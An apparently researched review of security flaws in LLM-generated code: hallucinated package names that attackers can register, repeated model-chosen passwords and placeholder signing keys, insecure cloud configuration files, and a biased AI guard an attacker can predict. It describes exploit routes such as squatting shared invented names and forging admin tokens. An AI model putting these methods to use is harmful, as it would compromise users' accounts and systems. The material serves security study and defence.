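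The overall rates fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024, so two years of progress seem to have made little difference. The comparison is imperfect because Churilov took names from install commands and import lines, whereas the earlier team mostly asked for lists. But the closest match in the older data also suggests little change. When the three OpenAI models wrote explicit Python install commands, 3.8% to 5.6% of the commands named packages that did not exist.

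Churilov reports that the gap between open and commercial models has disappeared at the frontier. That conclusion relies on one open model, DeepSeek V3.2, which is far larger than any open model in the 2024 study. Churilov cautions that smaller models still in use may invent names at rates like those of 2024. Size alone doesn't explain the differences in rates, though, since Claude Haiku 4.5 invented fewer names than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6.

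Reusing the old prompts made the studies easier to compare, but the prompts have been public since January 2025 and may be in the newer models' training data, which would lower the measured rates. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the experiment can't measure how often a name would return if a user repeated the question, and it produced no figure to compare with the 43% from 2024. The makers of the tested models have since released newer ones.

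### Checking names against the live registries

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper compared names with package lists that predated the experiment, so a package published after the list was made but before the experiment was mistaken for an invented one. For the fourth version, Churilov checked every remaining candidate directly against PyPI and npm, using two methods for each registry and two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as absent only if both methods failed to find it in both rounds. If a package did exist, Churilov used its creation date to check whether it existed when the model wrote the name, and still counted the name as invented if the package was created later.

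Churilov's biggest correction was to remove any name that appeared only in import lines and that a published mapping linked to a real package. Such names can come from correct code. For example, `import PIL` loads the Pillow package, but a script that treats PIL as a package name may record an error. A name stayed on the list if a model had put it in an install command even once, because the installer would fetch any package published under that name.

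For Claude Haiku 4.5, invented mentions fell from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 removed were import names. Rates fell by about a fifth for every model. Standard-library modules, the problem that Djire and colleagues identified, had not affected these counts.

The correction may still be incomplete for Python, because the mapping covers about 1,157 common import names and rarer ones still count as invented packages. JavaScript hardly has this problem, because its programs normally import a package under its own name. Churilov argues that confusion between modules and packages does not explain Python's higher rates, since the difference survived the correction. But some of the remaining difference could come from names that the mapping missed. The 2024 study instead found a higher average rate for JavaScript (21.3%) than for Python (15.8%).

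Import names probably distort other studies too. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) reported that 90 of the 179 names its detector flagged were already on PyPI, and described them as squats or low-quality lookalikes. But 54 of those 90 were names such as PIL and skimage, which programmers correctly use to import well-known packages, so many of the flagged imports may have worked.

### Names that several models invent

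If each model invented its own names, an attacker would need to know which model a victim used. In the 2024 data, 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models. Churilov found more agreement, with all five models inventing the same 104 names (88 for PyPI and 16 for npm) and exactly four models sharing another 128. Together these make up about 10% of the 2,282 distinct names in the study.

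The 104 names account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. On average, each appeared about 26 times in the 199,840 answers. Since a model answered each prompt only once, most of those appearances must come from different prompts, so an attacker would not need to match a victim's wording exactly. But 26 appearances is only about one in every 7,700 answers, so the attack depends on a very large number of people using these models.

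An outsider could not register all of the names. Four are in Ember's npm scope, and PyPI's rules against prohibited and confusingly similar names blocked most of the PyPI names on an earlier version of the list. Churilov cannot yet say how many of the current PyPI names are available. About 1% of all the invented names had been registered within six months.

To compare models in pairs, Churilov used the *Jaccard similarity*, which divides the number of names two models share by the number that either of them invented:

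J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The mean Jaccard similarity across the ten pairs of models was 0.219. For two lists of equal length, the fraction of each list that also appears in the other is 2J/(1 + J), so a score of 0.219 means that about 36% of each model's invented names are shared, not 22%. The closest pair, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, shared 344 of the 1,005 names that either invented, for a score of 0.342.

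These scores would be easier to interpret if Churilov had also run the same model twice. A model doesn't invent exactly the same names each time, so two runs would not score 1. If both runs produced the same number of names and half of the first run's names appeared in the second, the score would be only 0.33, close to the highest score between different models. The models may therefore be more alike in the names they tend to invent than 0.219 suggests.

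Churilov proposes two causes for the names that models have in common: shared training data and models extending the same naming conventions, as with Ember. If tutorials and forum posts refer to a package by its module name or a nickname, every company that trains on them teaches its model the same mistake. Either cause would make the problem hard for one company to fix for everyone, because other models would continue to produce the names.

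Both explanations are plausible, but Churilov did not test them by searching training data. Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from a registered package, which fits the idea that models reproduce real names with small errors. But this is weaker evidence than it seems, because PyPI has about 857,000 names and npm about 4.2 million, so near matches can occur by chance. Within two character changes, 81 of the 104 names match a registered package.

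### Agents and newer models

All of these experiments tested models that had to answer from memory. A coding agent can search for a package or try to install it, and choose another if the installation fails. This protects users from a name nobody has registered, but *Package Hallucinations* (Spracklen et al., 2025) warns that looking up a name gives false reassurance once an attacker has published a package under it. It is therefore useful to know how often agents propose invented names.

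Park tested this with models from 2025. A model first wrote 100 web-development tasks that each combined at least four specialised areas and called for the latest Python libraries. Eleven models attempted them from memory. Most answers contained no invented package names, but answers to some tasks that required several new libraries contained two to four. Park then manually gave the ten worst tasks to coding agents. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex produced roughly half as many invented names as the models had. The programming editor Cursor, which had live search and documentation tools, produced fewer still, but all three agents produced some.

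The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Park chose the ten tasks because the models had done badly on them, and some of those bad results would have been chance, so even the same models would probably have done better on a second attempt. The study also seems to have counted some valid import names as inventions, since its own example of an invented name is the one programmers use to import a monitoring library.

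In a more recent test, *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino gave 30 package names already known to be invented to ten models, including GPT-5.4 and versions of Claude Opus 4. The test measured whether the models would accept these names, not how often they would invent them. Without a registry lookup, failure rates ranged from 0% to 87%, and a 7-billion-parameter coding model did worst. With a lookup tool that Rubino makes, the rates fell to between 0% and 3%.

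Accepting made-up package names is still a weakness, because an agent may read them in a project's instructions, as happened with react-codeshift. When Djire and colleagues gave eight small open models prompts that already contained such names, the share of invented packages in the answers was up to 45 percentage points higher than with ordinary prompts.

Twist and Zhang found that agents working on established projects rarely add dependencies, so these agents have fewer opportunities to make such mistakes. An agent starting a new project has to choose all of its dependencies, so the risk is probably higher. Neither Park's ten tasks nor Rubino's 30 names can show how often current agents invent package names in ordinary new projects.

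## Sampling experiments: passwords, keys and account names

Unlike a package name, which a developer can look up in a registry, a password can't be checked on its own, because one that a model gives to thousands of people looks just like a unique one. The weakness is in how the model chooses the password, so researchers can detect it only by asking for a password many times and comparing the answers.

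In an early test for *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024), the security consultancy Trail of Bits asked ChatGPT and Claude to configure a Windows machine in the cloud. Both wrote a fixed administrator password into the configuration file. When asked for better passwords, ChatGPT listed some supposedly random ones without running any code to generate them. Trail of Bits predicted that the next person to ask would probably get the same list.

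A year later, the security company Kaspersky generated 1,000 passwords with ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek. According to FutureCIO, 88% of DeepSeek's passwords, 87% of Llama's and 33% of ChatGPT's failed Kaspersky's strength test. DeepSeek and Llama often wrote variations on the word "password". Passwords from newer models look much stronger, so the problem is harder to notice.

### Fifty passwords from each model

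The main study is Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation*, which came out in February 2026. Irregular, an AI security company, sent the request "Please generate a password" 50 times to each of three models, starting a new conversation each time. When GPT-5.2 offered several passwords in one answer, Irregular used the first. It published all the strings, which give these counts:

| Model | Distinct strings in 50 answers | Appearances of the most common string | Strings starting with the most common letter (either case) |
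|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 18 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49 | 2 | 45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 1 | 41 |

Claude generated `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` most often. Anyone who tried only that string against passwords made this way would succeed about 36% of the time. With 50 samples, the true share could plausibly be from 24% to 50%, but even 24% is far too high for a password.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly ever repeated a whole string. If a model produced one string 10% of the time, that string would appear at least three times in about nine out of ten samples of this size, so neither model is likely to have a string that common. But their strings had similar openings and used mostly a small set of characters.

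None of Claude's passwords used the same character twice. A random 16-character string drawn from 70 possible characters has no repeats about 16% of the time, so one such password would not be suspicious, but 50 in a row would practically never happen by chance. Irregular suggests the model avoids repeated characters because they look less random.

### Why strength meters approve of these passwords

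Irregular checked one of Claude's passwords with several strength meters. The password manager KeePass rated it at about 100 bits, and zxcvbn, a widely used estimator, estimated that cracking it would take "centuries".

A strength meter checks a single string for its length, its kinds of character, and any dictionary words or familiar patterns. If it finds no such words or patterns, it calculates the strength as if someone had picked each character at random. That is reasonable for a string from a password manager, but entropy is a property of the process that produced the string. The same 16 characters could have been an excellent password if a random generator had produced them and nobody had published them. A meter could detect that a model's password is predictable only if it had a list of the strings that models favour.

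### Testing the two entropy estimates

Irregular estimated the entropy of Claude's passwords by counting how often each character appeared at each position and applying the Shannon formula. The same capital letter came first in 52% of the passwords, and the first position had 2.08 bits of entropy. An even choice among 70 characters would have about 6.13 bits (log₂ 70). The 16 positions added up to about 27 bits, compared with 98 for a random string.

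Adding the positions is correct only if they are independent. In general,

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) ≤ H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ)

and the difference can be large. Imagine a model that writes only two passwords, equally often, and that these differ in all 16 positions. Each position has 1 bit of entropy, so the sum is 16 bits, but the choice between two passwords has only 1 bit.

Irregular's own sample suggests that 27 bits is too high. If one string has 36% of the probability, the total entropy can reach 27 bits only if the choice among the other strings has nearly 41 bits. If those other strings were equally likely, there would be more than a trillion of them, and the chance of any repeat among the other 32 passwords would be less than one in a billion. Those 32 passwords contained three repeats. An extremely uneven distribution could produce both the repeats and a high entropy, so this check makes 27 bits hard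 to believe but doesn't rule it out or provide a corrected figure.

Fifty answers are also too few to measure the entropy of whole strings directly. Even if all 50 had been different, applying the formula to their frequencies would have given only log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits.

Irregular estimated the entropy of GPT-5.2's passwords from the model's own probabilities. OpenAI's interface can report the five most likely options for each token (the pieces of text a model generates), and nearly every character in these passwords was its own token. The first character had about 2.19 bits of entropy, and most of the others had less than 1 bit. A 20-character password had about 20 bits in total, compared with more than 120 for a random one.

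This method handles dependence better, because the model calculates each character's probability from the characters it has already written. But Irregular applied it to a single answer, and a different opening could have made the later characters more or less certain. It also treated everything outside the top five as one option, which makes the estimate too low. Irregular also gives the wrong entropy for a position where one character had a probability of 99.7%. Its figure of 0.004 bits is −log₂ 0.997, which measures how surprising that character is, while the position's entropy is about 0.03 bits. The error is negligible there, but it would matter if Irregular had made it at less certain positions.

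Claude's passwords are much easier to guess in one attempt than GPT-5.2's, even though Claude's total is higher, at 27 bits against 20. Claude's most common password made up 36% of its samples, which corresponds to a min-entropy of only 1.5 bits, while GPT-5.2 showed no string that would be a good first guess.

The two weaknesses therefore suit different attackers. Twenty bits correspond to about a million equally likely passwords, too many to try on a login page that locks the account after a few failures. Irregular's cracking times apply to an attacker who has stolen a database of passwords protected by a simple hash (a one-way scrambling function) and can test guesses without limit. A password that an attacker can guess on the first attempt is vulnerable even on a well-protected login page.

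### Retests on more models

GitGuardian, a company that detects leaked secrets, followed up by collecting 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of Claude Opus 4.6's passwords were distinct, the lowest share of any model. The share was 50% to 60% for the open Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, while models in the GPT-5 family never repeated a password. The drop from 60% in Irregular's smaller test does not mean that Opus did worse, because the share of distinct passwords falls as the sample grows when one password is much more common than the others.

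Even the models that never repeated a password produced recognisable patterns. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the more repetitive models, put the same six-character sequence in 96% of its passwords. One four-character sequence appeared in passwords from models by four different companies, with an average frequency of 13%.

The studies differed in their details. Most of the Opus 4.6 passwords in Irregular's sample began with a capital letter, but GitGuardian reports that Claude Opus passwords always began with a lower-case one. A six-character sequence appeared in 21 of Irregular's 50 GPT-5.2 passwords but in 6% of GitGuardian's. Different prompts or settings may explain these differences. NDTV describes another Irregular sample from Claude, possibly from a different version, in which 23 of 50 passwords were distinct and one appeared ten times. That password was not the most common one in Irregular's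 published study.

It seems well established that Claude models repeat strings, but the most common string depends on the model version and probably on how the user accesses the model. An attacker who copied a string from a published study could therefore easily have the wrong one for a particular victim.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier was not surprised by Irregular's results and was more concerned that autonomous agents will create accounts for themselves (*LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, 2026). One of his readers retested Claude Sonnet 4.6 informally and got no repeated passwords, although the first 50 all started with a capital letter. GitGuardian found that all 200 of its Sonnet 4.6 passwords also started with a capital letter. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of newer models.

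### Why raising the temperature does not help

Raising the temperature seems an obvious remedy. The model gives each possible token *i* a score z*ᵢ*, and the temperature T determines how the scores become probabilities:

p*ᵢ* = exp(z*ᵢ*/T) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(z*ⱼ*/T)

Raising the sampling temperature weakens a strong preference for one token but does not remove it. If one token is 1,000 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is still about 32 times as likely at 2, because the ratio becomes 1,000^(1/2).

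Irregular's main test used a temperature of 0.7. At 1.0, the highest setting that Claude's interface allows, the most common password still came up in two of ten answers. At 0, it came up in all ten. The formula implies that raising the temperature to 1.0 should lower the share somewhat from the main test's 36%. Ten answers are too few to confirm this, but they do show that the maximum setting did not remove the problem.

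Researchers can run open models at much higher temperatures. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models for random numbers at temperatures up to 10. Higher temperatures brought the results closer to the requested distribution, but the numbers failed the statistical tests at every setting. At the highest temperatures, the models often failed to put the number in the required format. Temperature normally applies to the whole answer, so a setting high enough to randomise a password could also corrupt the generated configuration file around it.

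Post-training appears to be partly responsible for this predictability. When Gu and colleagues examined the probabilities for a random digit, the post-trained Qwen3-8B model put 66% on one digit. Its base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%, much closer to the correct 10%.

Telling a model to avoid its most common answer may only shift it to another predictable one. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100 chose 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of attempts.

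The failure is widespread. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate requests for each. Ten models failed on every distribution. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which using larger models or changing the temperature did not remove the problem. It also notes that models can describe a distribution accurately and still fail to sample from it.

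Models differ in how badly they fail, and Claude again showed the least variety in a test of seven models. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked each model to choose at random between equivalent options, 50 times per question at a temperature of 1.0. Their index divides the entropy of the answers by the maximum possible, so an even spread scores 1. On English text questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11 and the other six models scored between 0.49 and 0.78. The models were told to answer without reasoning first, so the scores may not apply to models that reason before they choose.

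Gu and colleagues also showed how an attacker could use such a bias. They told a model acting as a security guard to inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits picks the server it inspects least often. That attack would succeed 75% of the time against a truly random guard, but between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time against the three Gemini models.

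### Agents that could use a random generator

A coding agent can generate a password with a one-line command that takes random data from the operating system, rather than making one up. Password managers get their randomness the same way. Irregular found that agents often knew about this option but didn't use it.

Claude Code with Opus 4.5 usually wrote the password itself, and in one run it reasoned that such a simple request did not require any tools. With Opus 4.6, it usually ran a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but wrote one directly when asked to "suggest" one. Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, showed the same pattern. OpenAI's Codex sometimes used a secure generator and sometimes wrote a password that its reasoning described as strong and random. Irregular gives examples of these behaviours but no counts, so the study doesn't show how often each agent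 makes this mistake.

The wording of a request can affect how an agent chooses a password, even when the user never mentions one. Some agents often generated a properly random password when asked to set up a "secure" MariaDB database. But when asked to set up the database and then configure its main administrator account, they could use a password that the model wrote itself. A user who omits the word "secure" may be less likely to check the result.

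Irregular published several files containing passwords that agents had generated. The password in one database configuration had only letters and digits, unlike the passwords full of symbols that the models wrote in conversation. An attacker would therefore need samples from similar programming tasks. Irregular did not report how often the agents' passwords repeat. The 36% figure applies to direct requests for a password and may be too high or too low for passwords inside generated software.

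Asking a model for a program that generates passwords is safer than asking it for a password only if the program uses the right source of randomness. In 2024, Trail of Bits found that both ChatGPT and Claude used Python's ordinary `random` module instead of `secrets`, which is meant for passwords. The `random` module is unsuitable because an attacker who sees enough of its output can predict what comes next. Trail of Bits overstated the danger, however, when it warned that attackers could reconstruct the passwords because the module starts from the system clock. Python normally starts it from the operating system's randomness when that is available.

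### Signing keys in generated applications

Many of the secrets in generated software don't look random. For Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), researcher Bogdan Calin generated 20,656 complete web applications with models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1,182 of them contained the same placeholder secret, a phrase of ordinary English words.

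That is 5.7% of the applications, which seems low beside Claude's 36%, but Calin designed the study to produce variety. He explains in Invicti's podcast interview *20,000 Apps Under the Sea* (2025) that he made the prompts by randomly combining lists of themes, technologies and requirements, and that he also varied the temperature. The 5.7% is therefore pooled across models and prompts, so it applies even to an attacker who knows neither.

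Developers often use such placeholders as signing keys. When a user logs in, many web applications issue a token that records the user's identity and permissions. The server signs the token with a secret key so that it can detect changes. Anyone who knows the key can create a token that names another user or an administrator, and the server will accept it as genuine.

Calin demonstrated this on a restaurant ordering application that GPT-5 had written. He logged in as a customer, changed the role in his token to administrator, signed it with the placeholder that GPT-5 used most often, and accessed the administrator's pages.

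Each model had its own recurring secrets, and a few appeared across models. Calin attributes both patterns to training data, because companies train on much of the same public code but each adds its own material. Claude Sonnet's usual placeholder included an instruction to change it before the application went live, but this helps only if someone reads the file. Some newer models put the application's name or type in the secret, so applications no longer all share the same key. However, the added part is easy to guess because visitors can usually see an application's name and what it does.

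The models also reused test accounts, each with a sample email address and a very weak password. Invicti thinks these accounts may be worse than known signing keys, because an attacker can log in with them directly. The URLs of the login and registration pages were also predictable, which makes automated login attempts easier but would be harmless if the accounts were secure. Like the stock database user names that Check Point found, these details come from public examples that attackers can also read.

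The 1,182 applications contained the placeholder somewhere in their files, but Invicti does not report how many would have accepted a forged token. Some developers would replace the secret before deployment. But Calin had asked for production-ready applications, so the models were not simply writing classroom examples.

### Fewer classic flaws, but secrets remain

Calin found far fewer classic flaws, such as SQL injection, than he expected. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form and the application runs them. Automated code scanners produced thousands of alerts, but he estimates that only about 20 of those he checked were real. This is his impression from examining part of the collection. He did not measure a rate or compare the results with an older set of applications.

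A 2026 study by another security company, Xint, supports this. SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws* reports that Xint found 434 exploitable flaws in AI-built or AI-modified applications, very few of them injection flaws. Hard-coded or default secrets accounted for 11 of the 23 critical findings, more than any other cause.

Both companies sell tools that find such flaws, so they benefit if customers worry about them. Invicti has added the secrets and test accounts from Calin's study to its own scanner. It has also published all the generated applications, so other researchers can check the count of 1,182.

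Newer models can still make the same mistake. For Datadog's *Putting models to the secure coding test* (August 2026), Sonnet 5, Composer 2.5 and GPT 5.5 each built a document-sharing application twice, once with a plan and once without. In the application that Composer 2.5 planned before building, the server was supposed to read its signing key from a private setting. If the setting was missing, the server started anyway and used a placeholder written in the code. Datadog, which also sells security tools, judged this the most critical failure in the experiment. Composer's other application included a script that created a user account with a trivial password, while one of GPT 5.5's applications read its administrator account details from private settings.

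## Comparisons with human work: cloud permissions and settings

A password that a model gives to many people is unsafe no matter how people choose their own, so the experiments on secrets needed no human comparison. Cloud settings do need one, because engineers also leave storage open and grant excessive permissions, and models learned from files that those engineers published. A count of flaws in generated files is hard to interpret until researchers measure flaws in human-written files the same way.

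### One storage bucket and one access role

*Infrastructure as code* means declaring servers, storage, networks and permissions in files. Terraform is the most widely used tool for this. The cloud provider builds what the files declare, including any mistakes.

Suppose a user asks for somewhere to store customer invoices and a program that emails them. The file has to declare a *bucket*, which is a container for files in cloud storage, and a *role*, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on while it runs. The user has left all of these fields open:

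| Field | Restrictive value | Permissive value | What the permissive value exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket: who may read it | Named accounts | Anyone | Every invoice, to anyone who finds the address |
| Role: allowed actions | Read files | Every action | An attacker who takes over the program can also alter and delete |
| Role: where the actions apply | This bucket | The whole account | Data and servers unrelated to invoices |
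| Role: who may use it | The email program | Any account | All of the role's permissions, to outsiders |

A permissive access rule on a database does the same to a live application's records.

Under the principle of *least privilege*, each user or program should have only the permissions its task requires. The email program only needs to read files in one bucket, but it would work just as well with permission to do anything anywhere, so testing whether it works can't reveal the excess. A permission that is too narrow causes an immediate error, so trial and error favours broad permissions, whoever writes the file.

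A file can also omit a field, in which case the provider's default applies. Amazon has blocked public access to new buckets by default since April 2023, so a generated file that never mentions public access is safer now than before.

### A benchmark with a human baseline

Shaw's *Compared to What?* (August 2026) presents a benchmark that scans model-generated and human-written files with the same tools. Of its 100 scenarios, 60 need one cloud service and 40 need several working together. Shaw ran them on 12 model configurations: nine models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and three variants that reason in different ways. The standing instructions asked for production-ready files and did not mention security. Each configuration was given each scenario once, which produced 1,196 files instead of 1,200 because four would have exceeded the maximum output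 length.

For comparison, Shaw took 634 human-written templates from three public repositories. Three static analysis tools, Checkov, Trivy and KICS, then checked every file against their lists of rules and reported each breach as a finding. Shaw divided each file's total findings from all three tools by the number of resources it declares, such as buckets or roles.

#### Comparing files of equal size

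Findings per resource fall as files grow. Human-written files with one resource had 4.51 findings per resource, and those with twenty or more had 1.10. This may be because large files contain many minor connecting parts that few rules apply to, though Shaw doesn't test this explanation.

Human files averaged about five resources, while generated files averaged about three for simple scenarios and 50 for complex ones, so a comparison that ignores size can make either set look worse. The median human file had 1.00 findings per resource. For Claude Opus 4.6, the median was 4.00 on simple scenarios and 0.68 on complex ones, so the model looks much worse than people on simple scenarios and somewhat better on complex ones.

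Shaw therefore compared generated and human files within bands of similar size:

| Resources in the file | Generated findings per resource, as a multiple of human |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 2.4 |
| 3–5 | 2.3 |
| 6–10 | 1.8 |
| 11–20 | 2.3 |
| 20 or more | 1.4 (not statistically significant) |

With the bands combined, every configuration had between 3.21 and 3.87 times the human density. Shaw argues that the range is this narrow because the models share something, probably training data full of permissive public examples, so switching models would help little. If so, a remedy would have to change what models learn, as the security-aware training in *GenSIaC* (Li, Grella and colleagues, 2025) aims to do. Shaw also notes that the gap is widest for short files, which reviewers are least likely to check carefully.

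The combined figure depends heavily on those short files, since the ratio is 2.4 or less in five of the six bands. The measurement is also least reliable for short files, because Shaw's resource counter misses items in two formats, CloudFormation and Kubernetes, and finds an average of only about one resource per generated file. The undercount inflates the number of findings per resource and can put a large file in the smallest band.

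Shaw warns against comparing formats for this reason, but the matched comparison appears to include the two affected formats. It covers 999 generated files, and the collection has 836 Terraform files and 120 in Azure's format, so at least 43 of the 999 are in the affected formats. The paper gives no matched ratio for Terraform alone, so it is unclear how much of the 4.9 ratio would remain without those files.

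The human templates are also an imperfect control, because nobody wrote them for these scenarios and many are curated examples rather than live infrastructure. An example may leave out protective settings to stay short, or its author may have taken unusual care because others would copy it. Shaw does not say which effect is larger.

#### Prompts that asked for insecure settings

The benchmark's main limitation is that most of its prompts specified a secure or insecure configuration. One specified a server with a public address and an open remote-login port, so a model that opened the port was following an instruction. Shaw counted 52 of the 100 prompts as specifying an insecure state, 33 as specifying a protective one, and 15 as describing function alone. On those 15, the generated files had 4.01 times the human density. Lokesh Chauhan, who independently audited the published data, classified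 the prompts by different rules and found ten that described function alone, with a ratio of 2.50. The two classifications differ on a quarter of the prompts, and the function-only groups are small, with 149 and 103 files. The study therefore shows a gap between generated and human files, but it does not isolate the unprompted default.

The gap isn't due only to prompts that asked for insecurity. With those prompts excluded, every configuration still exceeded the human baseline, by 2.40 to 3.87 times under Shaw's classification and 2.48 to 4.21 times under Chauhan's. Even prompts that asked for protection produced more findings per resource than human files did. A request for a private bucket, for example, specifies only one of the bucket's fields.

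To isolate the default, researchers would need prompts that describe only what the infrastructure has to do. The set would have to be large enough that reclassifying a few prompts could not change the answer, and balanced across providers, formats and sizes. Shaw calls for such a set, and for engineers to write their own files for the same scenarios.

### Measurements with function-only prompts

Two other studies used prompts of this kind, but neither had a human baseline.

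*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a report from the security consultancy IOActive, tested 27 models and coding tools on 730 ordinary programming requests that contained no security terms. Automated detectors scored each answer as secure, partly secure or vulnerable. Infrastructure and cloud code scored 40.5%, compared with 60.8% for typical generated code. The weakness was concentrated in files that deploy software, such as container definitions and build pipelines. Of these, 57.5% were vulnerable, compared with 5.7% of the parts that connect services to each other. The report is inconsistent in places, giving its overall average as 58.1%, 58.9% and 59.8%, so small differences deserve little weight, but the ones above are large.

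*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) tested seven models on 17 tasks involving Amazon storage, encryption keys and networks. Each task had prompts at three levels: no security wording, general guidance, and detailed instructions that named checks from the scanners, Checkov and Trivy. Each level came with and without a sample file, and each model answered every version five times, for 3,570 answers in all. A generated file passed Checkov if it broke none of the rules, and passed Trivy if it had no finding of medium severity or worse.

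Almost no files passed when the prompt had no security wording. Among valid files from the three commercial models, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, none passed Checkov and between 1% and 5% passed Trivy. With the detailed instructions, 23.1% of Claude Opus 4's files passed Checkov and 92.5% passed Trivy. The Trivy pass rate was 79.2% for Gemini but only 16.4% for GPT-5.4, which was lower than its rate with general guidance. The four smaller open models hardly improved at any level of instruction.

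Claude's improvement suggests that its default files were insecure because the prompt did not require protection, and that Claude could add most of it when told exactly what to include. Exact instructions also helped with vulnerable library versions.

### When the request leans towards insecurity

*Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, February 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with prompts designed to invite bad settings. The researchers examined 430 infrastructure files from GitHub, found security problems in 341 of them, and reduced the problems to 89 recurring patterns. For each pattern, they wrote a scenario likely to reproduce it, such as a request to protect a password with an outdated algorithm.

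Only 7% of the resulting scripts were fully secure. GPT-4o produced an insecure script without any warning in 75% of cases, and Gemini in 56%. Adding the word "secure" to the request raised the share of secure scripts to 17% for GPT-4o and 8% for Gemini, according to the paper's summary, although the main text gives a maximum of 19%.

Like most of Shaw's prompts, these scenarios test what models do when a user leans towards an insecure choice, so the 7% is not a rate for ordinary requests. The figure is still useful because inexperienced users do make such requests and, given the lack of warnings, many would not learn of the problem. Both models are also old now.

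### Whether reasoning helps

Shaw used the benchmark to test whether a model writes safer files if it reasons first. Claude Opus 4.6 ran in three modes: answering directly, answering after being told to think step by step, and using Anthropic's *extended thinking*, which generates separate reasoning before the answer. On simple scenarios, extended thinking gave 13.2% fewer findings per resource than answering directly and 12.0% fewer than the step-by-step instruction. The instruction made almost no difference compared with answering directly. Each comparison used identical prompts, so the mixture of secure and insecure requests does not bias it.

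Complex scenarios showed reductions of similar size, but there were too few of them for statistical significance. GPT-5 did not improve significantly at high reasoning effort. Even a 13% reduction would leave most of a 3.5-fold gap.

Some of the reduction may come from temperature rather than reasoning. Anthropic's interface requires a temperature of 1.0 for extended thinking, and Shaw used 0.2 for the other two modes. In Flood's temperature test, the same model's security score rose from 56.4% at 0.2 to 59.1% at 1.0. The two studies score security differently, so Flood's result can't be used to calculate how much of the reduction came from temperature.

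Claude also did very little reasoning, using a median of 29 tokens on simple scenarios and 151 on complex ones. Shaw reports this as under 1% of the output, which is right for complex files, but it was about 3% for simple files, where the significant effect appeared. With so little reasoning in either case, the results are weak evidence of what a model could do if it reasoned at length about each permission.

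### Over-broad permissions in human files

Human-written infrastructure files are a poor standard for models to match. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by Vo, Dao and Fukuda that found a problem called "admin by default" in 84.5% of the Terraform repositories it covered. *TerraProbe* interprets this as evidence that over-broad administrator rights are among the most common defects in working infrastructure. If that is right, most of the public Terraform repositories a model learned from would have contained excessive permissions.

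Researchers define the term differently, so the figure needs careful interpretation. Firouzi and colleagues use it for granting administrator privileges by default, which violates the principle of least privilege. *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) uses it only for making a default user an administrator, and classes it as a warning sign rather than a vulnerability. Neither definition covers every over-broad cloud permission. For example, a role that can read every bucket in an account has too much access even if it is not an administrator.

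Counting by repository also produces much higher figures than counting by file. *GLITCH* (2022), which introduced a detector for several infrastructure languages, flagged "admin by default" in at most 5.7% of the scripts in any of its collections, and described many of the alerts as suspected false positives. That rate is compatible with the figure of 84.5% for repositories. If each file independently had a 5.7% chance of containing the problem, a repository with 32 files would have about an 85% chance of containing it at least once. This is only an illustration, because the languages differ, but it shows that the share of roles with the problem can be much lower than the share of repositories.

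For the same reason, comparing the 84.5% with a rate from generated files can't show whether models are better or worse than people. Verdet, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adoption of security policies by developers in terraform*, examined human-written files across cloud providers, and Vargas and colleagues summarise the result as widespread non-compliance. Vargas and colleagues add that the checks their generated files failed most often are also common failures in real repositories. Models therefore seem to repeat many human omissions, as the training data explanation predicts. Shaw's comparison suggests that they do so more often per resource declared.

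### What scanner findings count

A finding means that a file broke a rule, but many rules have little to do with keeping intruders out. Vargas and colleagues single out three checks as the most frequent failures: missing event notifications on a bucket (583 failures), missing copies in a second region (534) and missing network traffic logs (229). Logs help a company investigate an intrusion and copies help it recover from a loss, but a private bucket stays private without them. Much of the near-total failure on Checkov therefore reflects how demanding its checklist is.

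Severity ratings support the same conclusion. *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (Hase, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models on 458 infrastructure tasks and scanned the results with Checkov. A script typically broke five to fifteen rules, but about 70% of the breaches were rated low severity or informational, and none were rated critical. In Shaw's data, the two of the three scanners that supplied severity ratings rated 18% of their findings high or critical.

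Shaw's headline ratio of 3.5 is also weak evidence about permissions in particular. Of the 38,803 findings in generated files, 7% concerned identity and access, 12% concerned networking, and 70% fitted no standard category. The ratio might be higher or lower for over-broad roles alone, but the paper gives no separate human comparison for them.

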